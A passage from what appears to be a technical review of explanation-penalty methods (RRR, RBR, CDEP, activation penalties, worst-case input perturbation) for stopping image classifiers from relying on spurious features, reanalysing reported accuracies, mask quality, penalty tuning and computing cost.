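Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, also reweight the data. They train a network normally, then repeatedly retrain its last layer with new example weights. They use influence functions to choose the weights that should most reduce the loss on the worst-performing groups in a small labelled set. Because only the last layer changes and its loss is convex, they can keep the inverse Hessian and meet the assumptions behind the formula.

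The measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. A group is usually a combination of class and attribute, such as waterbirds on land. The method improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.0 percentage point over the best earlier method that used the same number of group labels.

*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) is the recent method closest to embedding tuning, though it does not use attribution. It trains a small network on top of a frozen image encoder with a contrastive loss, which pulls the embeddings of same-class images together and pushes those of different classes apart. The pull is strongest between images from the same patient that share a diagnosis but differ in the spurious attribute. Embedding tuning, by contrast, only requires both groups to be equally similar to the probe on average.

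SpurCon also needs few manual labels. An expert labels a small set of images, and the program averages their embeddings for each value of the attribute. Every other image gets the value whose average is most similar to its own embedding.

On chest X-rays where the spurious attribute was the presence of a medical device, a logistic regression on the original embeddings had a worst-group accuracy of 35.6%. Giving more weight to rare groups, using the predicted labels, raised it to 71.0%, and SpurCon reached 73.0%. On the waterbird photographs, the three accuracies were 58.1%, 79.4% and 87.1%. Once attribute labels were available, simple reweighting achieved most of SpurCon's gain on both datasets. Han and Tsvetkov did not include reweighting among their baselines, so their experiments do not show whether the influence loss makes better use of the labels than reweighting does.

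*BiasFlow* (2026) tests adding a penalty on the network's internal representation to GroupDRO, which uses attribute labels to train the classifier to reduce its loss on the worst group. The largest gains over GroupDRO alone were 12.5 and 13.3 percentage points, on two image datasets. This is some evidence that penalising representations can improve on group-based training alone, though *BiasFlow* penalises neither influence nor gradient similarity.

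## Whether a low score means the classifier no longer uses the feature

An explanation penalty can fall because the classifier has stopped using a feature, or because the explanation method no longer detects that the classifier is using it. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs evidence other than the penalty, such as a second explanation method or test images in which the feature no longer matches the label.

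### Scores from other explanation methods

Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods that use masks to correct a classifier, including RRR, RBR and CDEP. They tested them on the skin-lesion photographs and the two datasets with grey corner patches. On the patch datasets, RRR and RBR recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. CDEP came close on digits, with 97.1% accuracy, but reached only 76.7% on clothes, closing about 60% of the accuracy gap between the unpenalised network and one trained without patches.

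They also measured how much of the patch an explanation method still highlights after training. For each test image, they count the highlighted pixels inside the patch and divide by the size of the patch. They did this with input gradients, with GradCAM and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an image. The results for digits are averages over five runs:

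| Training | Test accuracy | Patch highlighted by input gradient | By GradCAM | By LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 78.9% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| RRR | 98.8% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| RBR | 99.1% | 2.0% | 15.2% | 37.7% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 37.9% |

RRR brought the input-gradient score to zero, but LIME still highlighted about a third of the patch. A variant of RRR that penalises GradCAM maps scored 1.5% on GradCAM and 11.9% on the input gradient. Each penalty lowered its own score most, but the other scores fell too, which is evidence that the networks really changed. CDEP did not have the advantage of being tested on the score it penalises, because none of the three methods was contextual decomposition.

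It is harder to tell how much reliance remained. The RRR network classified digits as well as a network trained without patches, so LIME's 32% probably reflects noise in LIME more than reliance on patches. Scores for a network trained without patches would have shown how much noise to expect, but the paper doesn't report any. The methods can also miss a feature that the network uses. In one example, GradCAM does not highlight the patch for the unpenalised network, although that network's test accuracy shows that it relied on patches.

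Disagreements like this are common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that divide a prediction among the input features, and argues that they all depend on assumptions. For example, a method may have to define what it means for a feature to be absent, or choose a reference input for comparison. The survey cites a study by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

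Sarpong and Commey also distinguish attribution from causation. Most attribution methods do not measure what would happen if someone changed a feature, unless further assumptions hold. Their survey is about explanations rather than penalties, but the same reasoning applies to a penalised score. A score of zero means only that the feature has no importance under one method's assumptions. Even after training with the penalty, a developer has to change the feature and see whether the prediction changes to find out whether it depends on that feature.

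### Lower scores without better accuracy

On the skin lesions, RRR halved the input-gradient score for the coloured patches, from 33% to 17%, and CDEP reduced the GradCAM score from 35% to 5%. LIME's score for the CDEP network rose slightly, from 64% to 67%. None of the methods improved accuracy on test images without patches:

| Training | Accuracy, benign images without patches and all malignant images | Accuracy, benign images with patches and all malignant images |
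|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 88.4% | 93.0% |
| RRR | 88.1% | 94.2% |
| RBR | 80.3% | 94.5% |
| CDEP | 87.9% | 92.3% |

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that a penalty can improve a network's explanations even when it does not improve accuracy. The table gives some reason to doubt that the networks relied less on the patches. Both test sets contain the same malignant images, so the benign ones account for the difference between the columns. Less reliance on patches should make this difference smaller. It was 4.6 points without a penalty and 4.4 with CDEP, but 6.1 with RRR and 14.2 with RBR. Patched images may be easier to classify for other reasons, which could explain why a difference remains but not why it grew with RRR and RBR.

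RBR scored 80.3% on the first test set, which is also about what a network would get by calling every lesion benign. The RBR network did not always do this, since it scored 94.5% on the second set, but it had become much worse at recognising benign lesions without patches.

The heatmaps for the RRR network pointed to another possible spurious feature, the dark corners of some photographs, which no mask covered. A network that stops using one spurious feature can rely more on another, and the penalty would not detect this.

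### Masks in the wrong place

If a penalty works by steering the network away from the marked feature, a mask on an unrelated area should do nothing. Friedrich and colleagues tested this with a small rectangle at the middle of the top or bottom edge, which touched neither the patch nor the digit. They also tried empty masks and masks that covered half of the patch. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no penalty:

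| Mask | RRR, digits | RBR, digits | CDEP, digits | RRR, clothes | RBR, clothes | CDEP, clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole patch | +19.9 | +20.2 | +18.2 | +31.1 | +29.3 | +18.4 |
| Half of the patch | +19.6 | +17.2 | +17.9 | +24.2 | +16.0 | +16.8 |
| Unrelated area | +3.3 | −22.1 | +17.8 | +1.4 | −37.3 | +12.2 |
| Empty | +1.0 | +1.5 | +3.5 | +1.3 | +1.4 | +6.0 |

RRR passed the test, since its small gains from unrelated masks were within the variation between runs. CDEP failed because, on digits, masks in the wrong place helped almost as much as correct ones. Its high accuracy there therefore does not show that the network learned to ignore what the masks marked. Rieger and colleagues reported 97.2% on DecoyMNIST from an experiment without this control.

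The rules of contextual decomposition narrow down the possible causes. The rectangle usually lies on the black border of a digit image. If black has the value 0, the rectangle's CD score is zero in any network, so it should have the same effect as an empty mask. Their effects differed by 14 points, so the border pixels presumably had a nonzero value after rescaling. The penalty would then have limited the network's response to plain background. Because a convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere in the image, this could also have weakened the network's response to a plain grey patch in the corner. Friedrich and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they recommend examining CD and CDEP more closely.

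Unrelated masks seriously harmed classifiers trained with RBR. The standard deviations were 40 points on digits and 25 on clothes, which suggests that training collapsed in some runs but not others. Marking the wrong area could therefore produce a worse classifier than marking nothing.

Incomplete masks caused fewer problems. Friedrich and colleagues describe the results as nearly equal to those with complete masks. This is true for digits, but on clothes RRR lost 7 points and RBR lost 13. Half a mask still worked surprisingly well, given that the patch has a uniform brightness and the uncovered half reveals the label as clearly as the whole.

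They also varied the number of training images with masks. Accuracy rose with the number of masks for every method, but RRR needed masks on only a few dozen of the 60,000 images to overcome the patches. The penalty evidently changes a rule that the network applies to all the images, rather than correcting each one separately.

Neither CDEP nor RBR could restore the lost accuracy when the penalty was added only after ordinary training on patched images. Both methods may therefore fail to repair a classifier that already relies on the feature, even if they work when the penalty is active from the start.

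### Swapped tags in deeper networks

The networks in the patch experiments had only a few layers. Zhang and colleagues tested larger networks on 5,232 chest X-rays of children and 8,260 knee X-rays, to which they added text tags. On the chest images, the tag was "ABC" for a normal chest and "XYZ" for pneumonia. The knee images had a different tag for each of five grades of arthritis.

They then tested each network on two versions of the test images. In the first, the tags matched the diagnosis as they had in training. The second had the two chest tags swapped and the knee tags reassigned at random. A classifier that ignores the tags should do equally well on both, which can be checked without an explanation method.

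Besides RRR and RBR, they tested a method of their own, the targeted activation penalty. It penalises the activations (the outputs of the network's units) at the position of the spurious feature. This is possible because a convolutional layer keeps the spatial arrangement of the image, so a tag in the top left corner mainly affects the top left of each layer's output. With $T$ penalised layers, the penalty is

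$$L_{\text{expl}} = \frac1T\sum_{l=1}^{T}\big\lVert m^{(l)}\odot A^{(l)}\big\rVert_1$$

where $A^{(l)}$ is the sum of the activations over all the channels of layer $l$ and $m^{(l)}$ is the mask, shrunk to the size of that layer. Before shrinking the mask, the method widens it by one pixel on each side, because units just outside the tag also respond to it. The activations come from the ordinary forward pass, so the penalty contains no derivatives.

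The penalty also affects the input gradient. A ReLU unit that outputs zero because its input is negative passes on neither a signal nor a gradient. Zhang and colleagues prove that switching off every unit that receives input from a pixel makes the gradient for that pixel zero. In a deep layer, however, each unit receives input from a large part of the image, so the units that receive input from the tag cover a much larger area than the widened mask. The proof therefore does not guarantee that the penalty removes all use of the tag in practice.

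The table shows the F1 score for pneumonia, first with the tags as in training and then with the tags swapped. The numbers in the names VGG-16, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 are the numbers of layers. All results are averages over five runs.

| Training | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images without tags | 0.916 → 0.913 | 0.925 → 0.919 | 0.942 → 0.943 |
| Tags, no penalty | 0.986 → 0.717 | 0.974 → 0.711 | 0.994 → 0.426 |
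| Tags, RRR | 0.936 → 0.928 | 0.922 → 0.891 | 0.994 → 0.429 |
| Tags, RBR | 0.974 → 0.825 | 0.927 → 0.923 | 0.952 → 0.922 |
| Tags, activation penalty | 0.930 → 0.922 | 0.926 → 0.923 | 0.941 → 0.945 |

RRR worked on VGG-16 and worked fairly well on ResNet-18, but did not work at all on DenseNet-121. RBR worked on ResNet-18 and nearly as well on DenseNet-121, but VGG-16 still relied heavily on the tags. So depth alone does not determine whether a penalty works, and a penalty that works on one network may fail on another.

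When RRR failed on DenseNet-121, the network was practically unpenalised. Zhang and colleagues chose each λ by the loss on validation images with swapped tags, and the best value for this network was only 10⁻⁷. This explains why its results match those in the row above. The experiment shows that their search found no useful strength for the penalty, not that the network still relied on the tags under a strong one. In a second experiment, which used a bright or dark stripe instead of the tag, RRR had a large effect on DenseNet-121 but made it nearly useless, with an F1 of about 0.5 whether or not the stripes matched the diagnosis.

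The knee X-rays were harder. The next table gives the average error in grades, so lower is better:

| Training | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images without tags | 0.49 → 0.49 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.61 → 0.60 |
| Tags, no penalty | 0.00 → 1.59 | 0.00 → 1.64 | 0.00 → 1.65 |
| Tags, RRR | 0.28 → 1.17 | 0.82 → 1.22 | 1.18 → 1.23 |
| Tags, RBR | 0.41 → 1.42 | 0.26 → 1.30 | 0.76 → 1.32 |
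| Tags, activation penalty | 0.40 → 0.59 | 0.60 → 0.61 | 0.60 → 0.62 |

With reassigned tags, every network trained with RRR or RBR was off by more than one grade on average, about twice the error of a network trained without tags. The DenseNet-121 trained with RRR had almost as high an error with the original tags, so it had mostly failed to learn the task. The small change in its error when the tags were reassigned is therefore not enough to show that it ignored them.

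Networks trained with the activation penalty performed nearly as well as those trained without tags in almost every case. The penalty was less successful with stripes on the knee images, where DenseNet-121's error rose from 0.53 to 0.85 when the stripes changed. It did slightly worse than RRR (97.9% against 98.7%) on digits with corner patches, where the network had only two convolutional layers. It also applies only to convolutional networks, although Zhang and colleagues hope to extend it to others.

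### Small gradients with the tag still in use

Zhang and colleagues also examined where the tag remained visible inside the networks. For the input gradient and each of four layers, they took the quarter of the positions with the largest values and measured how much of the tag's area these positions covered.

In the VGG-16 for knees, RRR, which penalizes input gradients, reduced the share of the tag covered by the largest gradients from 66% to 2%. But the largest activations in the last of the four layers still covered the whole tag, and reassigning the tags raised the error from 0.28 to 1.17. In the same kind of network trained on chest X-rays, RRR reduced the coverage to zero for the gradients and 5% for the last layer's activations, and swapping the tags made almost no difference. A small input gradient on the tag therefore doesn't show that the network has stopped using it.

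Zhang and colleagues describe the spurious signal as re-emerging in deeper layers. Their figures for the knee network suggest that it was present throughout and missing only from the gradient, since the largest activations covered at least 99% of the tag in all four layers. High coverage in the early layers doesn't show reliance on the tag, because networks trained without tags also had it, at 99% or more in the first three layers of this VGG-16. Early layers respond to edges, and printed text has many of them. In the last layer, the network trained without tags had only 2% coverage, so high coverage suggests reliance only in that layer.

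The activation penalty reduced coverage in the last layer to 6% or less in every network. This alone is weak evidence that the penalty worked, because it acts directly on that layer's activations. The results with changed tags are better evidence.

The paper does not explain which version of RRR it used in the comparison. The formula it gives sums the network's outputs over the classes without taking logarithms. If the outputs are probabilities, they always add up to 1, so the penalty is always zero. RRR did have an effect in several networks, so the code must have used something other than a plain sum of probabilities.

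### Zero slope at the training points

A network can respond strongly to a tag while its gradient at the tag is close to zero, because a tag is either present or absent. Suppose, for example, that the output depends on the tag as $3t^2-2t^3$, where $t$ is 1 if the tag is present and 0 if it is absent. The slope, $6t-6t^2$, is zero at both $t=0$ and $t=1$, even though the output rises from 0 to 1 between them. If every training example has one of these two values, the RRR and RBR penalties are both zero. Deleting the tag would lower the output by 1, so a deletion score would detect that the network uses the tag.

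The theorem by Heo and colleagues on Gaussian processes addresses this problem in general. It concerns two features, the second of which is irrelevant. The process assumes that outputs at nearby inputs are similar, with a correlation of

$$k(x,\tilde x)=\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{2}\frac{(x_i-\tilde x_i)^2}{\theta_i^2}\Big)$$

between two inputs $x$ and $\tilde x$. The length scale $\theta_i$ determines how far feature $i$ has to move before the output can change much, so a long length scale means a smooth function. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

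- Each $1/\theta_i^2$ has a gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so its average is $\alpha/\beta$. A small $\alpha/\beta$ makes the function smooth in both directions. The developer cannot make it smooth along the irrelevant feature only.
- The fitted function has a slope of exactly zero along the second feature at every training point.
- The change $\delta$ in the second feature is small compared with the distance to the training points.

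Under these assumptions, the theorem gives a lower bound on the change in the output:

$$f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\;\ge\;\frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\;\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the expression grows like the terms in brackets, apart from constants that depend on the training data. The proof treats the zero slopes as extra observations, calculates the function that fits all the observations and compares its values at the two points. The bound is small for every input only if $\alpha/\beta$ is small, but a small $\alpha/\beta$ also makes the function smooth in the relevant feature.

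The theorem is better read as a description of how the change scales with smoothness than as a guaranteed minimum. If every training output is zero, the fitted function is zero everywhere, so the bound's hidden constants can be zero. The proof also averages over the length scales while holding fixed a term that depends on them. Even without the theorem, $3t^2-2t^3$ shows that a function can have zero slope at the training points and still change between them.

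An appendix extends the analysis to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. It estimates the change in output to be on the order of the squared size of the weights times the size of the change in the irrelevant features. But the derivation only gives an upper bound, so it shows that small weights keep the change small but doesn't show that large weights make it large.

In Heo and colleagues' two-dimensional example, the gradient penalty straightened the decision boundary only when combined with a strong penalty on the parameters. Their proposed alternative, training on altered inputs, produced nearly vertical boundaries without a strong parameter penalty.

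The theorem covers penalties on the input gradient. Heo and colleagues suggest that it may also hold for other local explanation methods that, like differentiation, are linear operations on the function. Contextual decomposition doesn't fit this description, because its scores depend on how the layers and ReLUs compute the function. RBR's product of two derivatives is not linear either. No one has proved or disproved a comparable result for either method. A CD penalty would detect the tag in the invented example, but a score of zero for the tags in the training set does not determine how the network will respond to a tag it has never seen.

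### Training on altered inputs

Heo and colleagues propose to change the marked features during training and require the prediction to stay correct. With $m$ for the mask, $\ell$ for the classification loss and $\epsilon$ for the change, the loss for one example is

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+a\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),y\big)$$

The number $\kappa$ limits how far each marked feature can move, and $a$ sets the weight of the second term. Finding the worst possible change exactly is too difficult, so they tried three approximations:

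- **Random noise** adds random changes to the marked features and averages the loss.
- **Worst-case search** takes seven gradient steps towards the change that raises the loss most. It may miss the worst one.
- **Interval bounds** carry a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. Training then assumes the lowest logit in the range for the correct class and the highest for every other class. This covers every allowed change, but it works poorly in large networks.

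A second theorem gives an upper limit on how much the output can change after such training. The limit is proportional to the largest distance, along the irrelevant feature, from any input to the nearest one where the model has a low loss. If training succeeds everywhere, this distance is zero and the output cannot change, however unsmooth the function is, but the theorem does not show that training will succeed.

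When there are many irrelevant features, a classifier with a low score often still uses them. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear regression in which $D$ irrelevant features all equal the correct answer, while the one relevant feature equals it plus noise with variance $1/K$. After training with random noise, the relevant feature has a weight of $K/(K+D)$. With $K=10$, this weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature but 0.01 for a thousand, because averaging over the irrelevant features cancels out their noise. A large coloured area in an image is a similar case.

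Replacing the marked region in copies of the training images is a simpler version of the same idea. Friedrich and colleagues tested this with random pixels in place of the patch, and it reached 98.9% on digits and 87.7% on clothes, which is as good as RBR and requires no explanation method. But when the masks covered only half the patch, it gained just 7 points on digits and 3 on clothes over no correction, because the remaining half still revealed the label in every copy. RRR tolerated incomplete masks much better.

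### CDEP and RRR on harder datasets

Heo and colleagues compared these methods with RRR and CDEP on three datasets. They left out RBR because its code was not public and they considered it difficult to reimplement. Their version of Decoy-MNIST is harder than the original. Each image is half digit and half decoy, and the two halves swap places at random. The decoy reveals the label in the training images but corresponds to a different digit in the test images.

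The leaf photographs are those Shao and colleagues used, with the background replaced by an average colour in the test images. The table gives average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy, in per cent, over three runs. The groups in the first two datasets are the classes. In the third dataset, the skin lesions, they are benign without a patch, benign with a patch and malignant.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Leaves | Skin lesions |
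|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 15.1 / 10.5 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 77.3 / 55.9 |
| RRR | 72.5 / 46.2 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 76.4 / 60.2 |
| CDEP | 14.5 / 10.0 | 67.9 / 54.2 | 73.4 / 60.9 |
| Random noise | 29.5 / 19.5 | 76.3 / 64.5 | 77.1 / 55.2 |
| Worst-case search | 67.6 / 51.4 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 78.7 / 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 / 47.6 | 76.6 / 73.8 | 75.1 / 64.2 |
| Worst-case search and RRR | 96.9 / 95.8 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 79.6 / 67.5 |
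| Interval bounds and RRR | 96.9 / 95.0 | 81.7 / 80.1 | 78.4 / 65.2 |

CDEP had no effect on Decoy-MNIST and did not help on the leaf photographs, where its worst-group accuracy varied by 25 points between runs. Heatmaps of the photographs suggest that the network trained with CDEP still relied mainly on the background.

Heo and colleagues give several reasons why their results for CDEP are worse than those of Rieger and colleagues. The spurious feature in their decoy images is much larger than a corner patch. On the skin lesions, they trained a small network from scratch, whereas Rieger and colleagues started from a pretrained VGG-16. They also measured worst-group accuracy instead of F1 and AUC. They say CDEP did not surpass RRR on the skin lesions. Its worst-group accuracy was slightly higher, but the difference is far smaller than the variation between runs.

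CDEP's penalty may also have been too weak on Decoy-MNIST. Heo and colleagues tried values of λ up to 1,000 for CDEP, while Friedrich and colleagues found that 1,000,000 worked best on their patch datasets. The networks and images differ, so the same value need not suit both. Adding CDEP to worst-case search raised average accuracy on Decoy-MNIST from 67.6% to 84.8%, so the CD scores were of some use there.

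The accuracies for the three groups of skin lesions show what the higher worst-group accuracy consists of:

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| RRR | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| CDEP | 72.1% | 98.9% | 62.2% |
| Worst-case search and RRR | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% |

CDEP raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch by 16 points and lowered it on cancers by 17. The average accuracy across these two groups was 67.8% without a penalty and 67.2% with CDEP, so the network classified more lesions as benign but was no better at telling a cancer from a benign lesion when neither had a patch. A developer might achieve much the same by raising the threshold for a cancer diagnosis, and in a clinic the missed cancers would probably be the more serious error. RRR had a similar effect, with a slightly worse average of 65.2%.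 Only worst-case search combined with RRR improved the average noticeably, to 70.0%.

The combined methods gained most on Decoy-MNIST, where each component alone reached about 70%. To find out why, Heo and colleagues measured the gradients on the decoy half of the training images. Their typical size was 0.0023 with RRR and 6.7 with interval bounds, so RRR suppressed the decoy far more in absolute terms. Relative to the gradients on the digit half, however, the decoy gradients were 0.26 with RRR and only 0.05 with interval bounds. RRR had shrunk the gradients on both halves, which lowers the penalty without shifting the network's reliance towards the digit. Interval bounds did shift it towards the digit but left a strong response to the decoy. The combination did well on both measures.

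They also tested RRR and worst-case search on about 600 photographs from six ImageNet classes, using a pretrained ResNet-18. RRR reduced accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%. With noise added to the spurious regions, the RRR network's accuracy was 82.2%, lower than the unpenalised network's 87.5%. Combining RRR with worst-case search gave 94.6% on normal images and 93.8% with noise, so this network lost little accuracy and was much less sensitive to the spurious regions.

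In one test on the skin lesions, Heo and colleagues directly changed the spurious feature by painting over the patch in benign images with an average colour. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% after worst-case search, from 98.5% to 81.6% after interval bounds, and from 99.6% to 82.5% after interval bounds with RRR. The painted area may itself have lowered accuracy, and the results varied widely between runs. Even so, the 37-point drop after worst-case search suggests that this network still relied on the patch to classify lesions as benign, although its worst-group accuracy was higher than that of RRR or CDEP. The paper does not report this test for networks trained with RRR or CDEP alone.

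## Annotations, tuning and computing cost

Before training with an explanation penalty, a developer has to obtain masks and choose λ. The training then takes more time and memory than usual.

### Features that nobody marked

A penalty only discourages using features that the masks cover. In the skin-lesion photographs, the masks covered the coloured patches but not the rulers that doctors often place beside a lesion they believe is cancerous. In a rough count, Rieger and colleagues found a ruler or similar measure in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. Their heatmaps showed that the networks had learned to use the rulers whether or not they were trained with CDEP.

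By this count, about 23% of the images with a ruler are malignant, compared with 11% of all images. Training weights the two classes equally, which strengthens this association by giving malignant images 72% of the total weight among images with a ruler. A network can therefore lower its training loss by treating a ruler as a sign of cancer.

Rieger and colleagues take the rulers as further evidence that CDEP is needed, but the rulers also show that CDEP depends on masks. Someone had to notice the rulers in the heatmaps of a trained network. To remove their influence, a developer would have to mark them, train again and then check what the new network relied on.

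### Where masks come from

Shao and colleagues used masks from human annotators for the source tags on horse photographs and the backgrounds of leaf photographs. A person can outline a feature of any shape, but Heo and colleagues say marking every example is laborious and non-trivial. They suggest automating the work when the feature occurs systematically or is easy to recognise, as with the colour rule used to find the skin patches. Such a rule takes almost no effort per image, but its errors recur throughout the dataset.

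Salient-Imagenet contains 52,521 photographs from 232 classes, with masks for both relevant and spurious regions. It uses maps of where individual neurons respond to extend human judgements to far more images than people could have marked by hand.

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid drawing masks altogether by using a second network, the teacher:

1. Train the teacher on a small set of images without the spurious feature.
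2. Compute its input gradients on the remaining training images, take their absolute values and rescale them to lie between 0 and 1.
3. Mark every pixel whose value is below a threshold τ as irrelevant.

If tags did not predict the diagnosis in the teacher's training data, the teacher should give them little weight, so the masks should include them. The masks will also include other pixels that the teacher gives little weight, some of which may be relevant. Raising τ makes the masks cover more of the tag, but also more of these other pixels.

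The clean set was 10% or 1% of the training images, which for the chest X-rays means at most 523 or 52 images. The table gives the F1 score for pneumonia with the tags swapped, first with exact masks and then with masks from the 10% teacher at τ = 0.01:

| Penalty | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 0.928 → 0.496 | 0.891 → 0.805 | 0.429 → 0.348 |
| RBR | 0.825 → 0.719 | 0.923 → 0.793 | 0.922 → 0.815 |
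| Activation penalty | 0.922 → 0.906 | 0.923 → 0.905 | 0.945 → 0.934 |

The activation penalty lost less than 0.02 in every network. It did almost as well with masks from the 1% teacher, although that teacher was a poor classifier, with an F1 of 0.668. A network can evidently help find irrelevant pixels before it is good at the task.

RRR and RBR lost at least 0.08 in every network. RRR's results on VGG-16 had a standard deviation of about 0.4, so training probably collapsed in some runs. For RBR on VGG-16, the search selected the smallest λ tried, and random masks gave the same F1 as the teacher's masks, so the penalty was probably too weak to matter. With τ raised to 0.1, RBR on DenseNet-121 failed to converge in at least three of five runs.

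Teacher masks worked less well on the knee X-rays, where even the 10% teacher was off by about one grade on average. With the tags reassigned, the average error with the activation penalty was between 0.76 and 1.01 grades, compared with about 0.6 with exact masks. With RRR and RBR, it was at least 1.20 grades.

Using random masks shows how much the masks' location matters. With the activation penalty on chest X-rays, random masks gave DenseNet-121 an F1 of 0.302, lower than with no penalty. They gave VGG-16 an F1 of 0.875, so most of the improvement over the unpenalised network's 0.717 did not depend on finding the tags. On the digits with corner patches, random masks worked nearly as well as the teacher's.

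Unlike hand-drawn masks or a colour rule, a teacher can mark a feature that no person has identified. In principle it could cover rulers as well as patches. But the developer needs images in which these features do not predict the label, and must know that they don't. Zhang and colleagues knew this because they set the clean images aside before adding the tags.

Such images also have uses other than masks. In the same experiments, attention transfer, which trains a network to match the teacher's activations, reached 0.909 on VGG-16 and 0.903 on ResNet-18. This matches the activation penalty with teacher masks, though it did worse on DenseNet-121 (0.892).

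### Choosing λ

Shao and colleagues used very different values of λ from one experiment to the next:

| Experiment | λ for RBR | λ for RRR |
|---|---|---|
| DecoyMNIST | 0.001 | 10 |
| Toy colours with a decoy | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Toy colours, one rule penalised | 10 | 0.1 |
| Leaf photographs | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Horses and dogs | 10,000,000 | 1 |
| MNIST, robustness | 100,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Toy colours, robustness | 0.000000001 | 0.0001 |

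The leaf and horse experiments both used VGG-16, yet their penalty weights (λ) for RBR differ by a factor of 100 billion. In most of the experiments, λ was chosen based on the relative size of the penalty and the classification loss, so it mainly compensates for the penalty's raw size.

The RBR loss, as printed, averages the classification term over examples but sums the penalty over examples and marked features. Larger batches and larger masks therefore both increase the penalty relative to the classification loss.

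The units of the input matter even more. If a developer stores pixels as values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 and adjusts the first layer to keep the network's outputs the same, each input gradient becomes 255 times smaller and the squared RRR penalty becomes about 65,000 times smaller. RBR multiplies two quantities that each contain a derivative with respect to the pixel, so its penalty can become up to 65,000 squared, or about 4 billion, times smaller.

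RBR's influence term also sums derivatives over every parameter, so its magnitude depends on the network's size and on how much those derivatives cancel. The term shrinks as the classifier becomes confident, so a λ that balances the two losses early in training may be far too small later.

CD scores are shares of a logit and contain no derivatives, so they avoid the problem with pixel units in this example, but they still grow with the size of the logits and the number of groups. Rieger and colleagues searched a narrower range, from 0.1 to 10,000.

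Zhang and colleagues searched for the best λ in factors of ten, from 1 to 10⁹ for RBR and from 10⁻⁹ to 1 for RRR. With exact masks around the tags, the best values for RBR ranged from 10³ to 10⁷. For digits with corner patches, the best value was 10⁴, which is 10 million times the value Shao and colleagues used on nearly the same images. The two studies used different networks and software, so a published λ for RBR is of little use as a starting point for a new implementation.

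Accuracy can also depend on settings other than λ. Heo and colleagues tested different λ values for RRR on their harder version of DecoyMNIST. Average accuracy was 39.2% at λ = 5 and between 48.0% and 50.1% for λ from 20 to 1,000. Their best RRR result, 72.5%, came from a search that also varied the penalty on parameter size. The λ test lists 64.1% for λ = 10, but this entry exactly matches the paper's result for GroupDRO, including the worst-group accuracy and both standard deviations, so it may be a copying error. Accuracy varied less with λ when RRR was combined with worst-case search, staying between 95.6% and 96.9% for λ from 0.1 to 1.5.

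### Validation data without the spurious link

Developers normally choose settings by comparing networks on validation data (labelled data kept out of training). If the spurious feature still predicts the label in that data, this procedure favours networks that use the feature. On chest X-rays with the original tags, an unpenalised VGG-16 had a higher F1 than the same network trained with any of the penalties. A search on such images would tend to choose a λ close to zero.

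Zhang and colleagues avoided this by choosing λ on validation images with swapped or reassigned tags. Heo and colleagues did the same for their digits, using validation images whose decoys corresponded to wrong labels. For the skin lesions, they split the available photographs at random, so the validation set had benign lesions without patches but no malignant lesions with patches. Rieger and colleagues chose λ for DecoyMNIST by cross-validation but do not mention changing the patches in the validation images. Comparing the sizes of the two losses requires no such data but does not test whether the classifier has stopped using the feature.

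Results tuned on altered validation images are optimistic for a developer who has no such images. Zhang and colleagues reserved a tenth of the training images for validation, as many as the 10% teacher was trained on. A developer with that many images free of the spurious link could also train on them directly. With the tags swapped, the 10% teacher had an F1 of 0.869 on the chest X-rays, below the activation penalty's 0.922 or more with exact masks. On the knee X-rays, its average error was 1.03 grades, higher than with the activation penalty but lower than that of any network trained with RRR or RBR, even with exact masks.

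As a partial solution, a developer can use the masks to paint over the marked regions in ordinary validation images, or to swap tags between images, and then choose the λ that gives the best accuracy on the altered images. This is easy for a tag in a corner but harder for a background, because the altered images may look unlike the images the classifier will be used on. The method also doesn't address unmarked features.

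### Why the penalties differ in cost

Ordinary training needs one round of differentiation, RRR needs two, and RBR needs three. Each round runs back through the calculations before it, so the software has to keep their intermediate results in memory.

CDEP needs only one round, but it adds a forward calculation for β and γ. Each takes as much memory as a layer's normal output, and every group of features needs its own decomposition.

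Rieger and colleagues say that CDEP is often orders of magnitude faster and more memory-efficient than recent gradient-based methods, and that it needs only a small constant amount of memory beyond ordinary training. Their measurements on DecoyMNIST, with batches of 64 images, do not support this:

| Training | Seconds per epoch | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.7 | 0.027 GB |
| RRR | 11.2 | 0.046 GB |
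| CDEP | 17.1 | 0.068 GB |
| Expected gradients | 17.8 | 0.046 GB |

CDEP took about 50% more time and memory than RRR, and 2.5 times as much memory as ordinary training. The paper describes these requirements as similar to those of existing methods and says CDEP's advantage appears when the early layers are frozen, but it gives no timings for that case. The closest evidence is that memory limited RRR to batches of 16 on the skin lesion images.

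### Measurements for RBR

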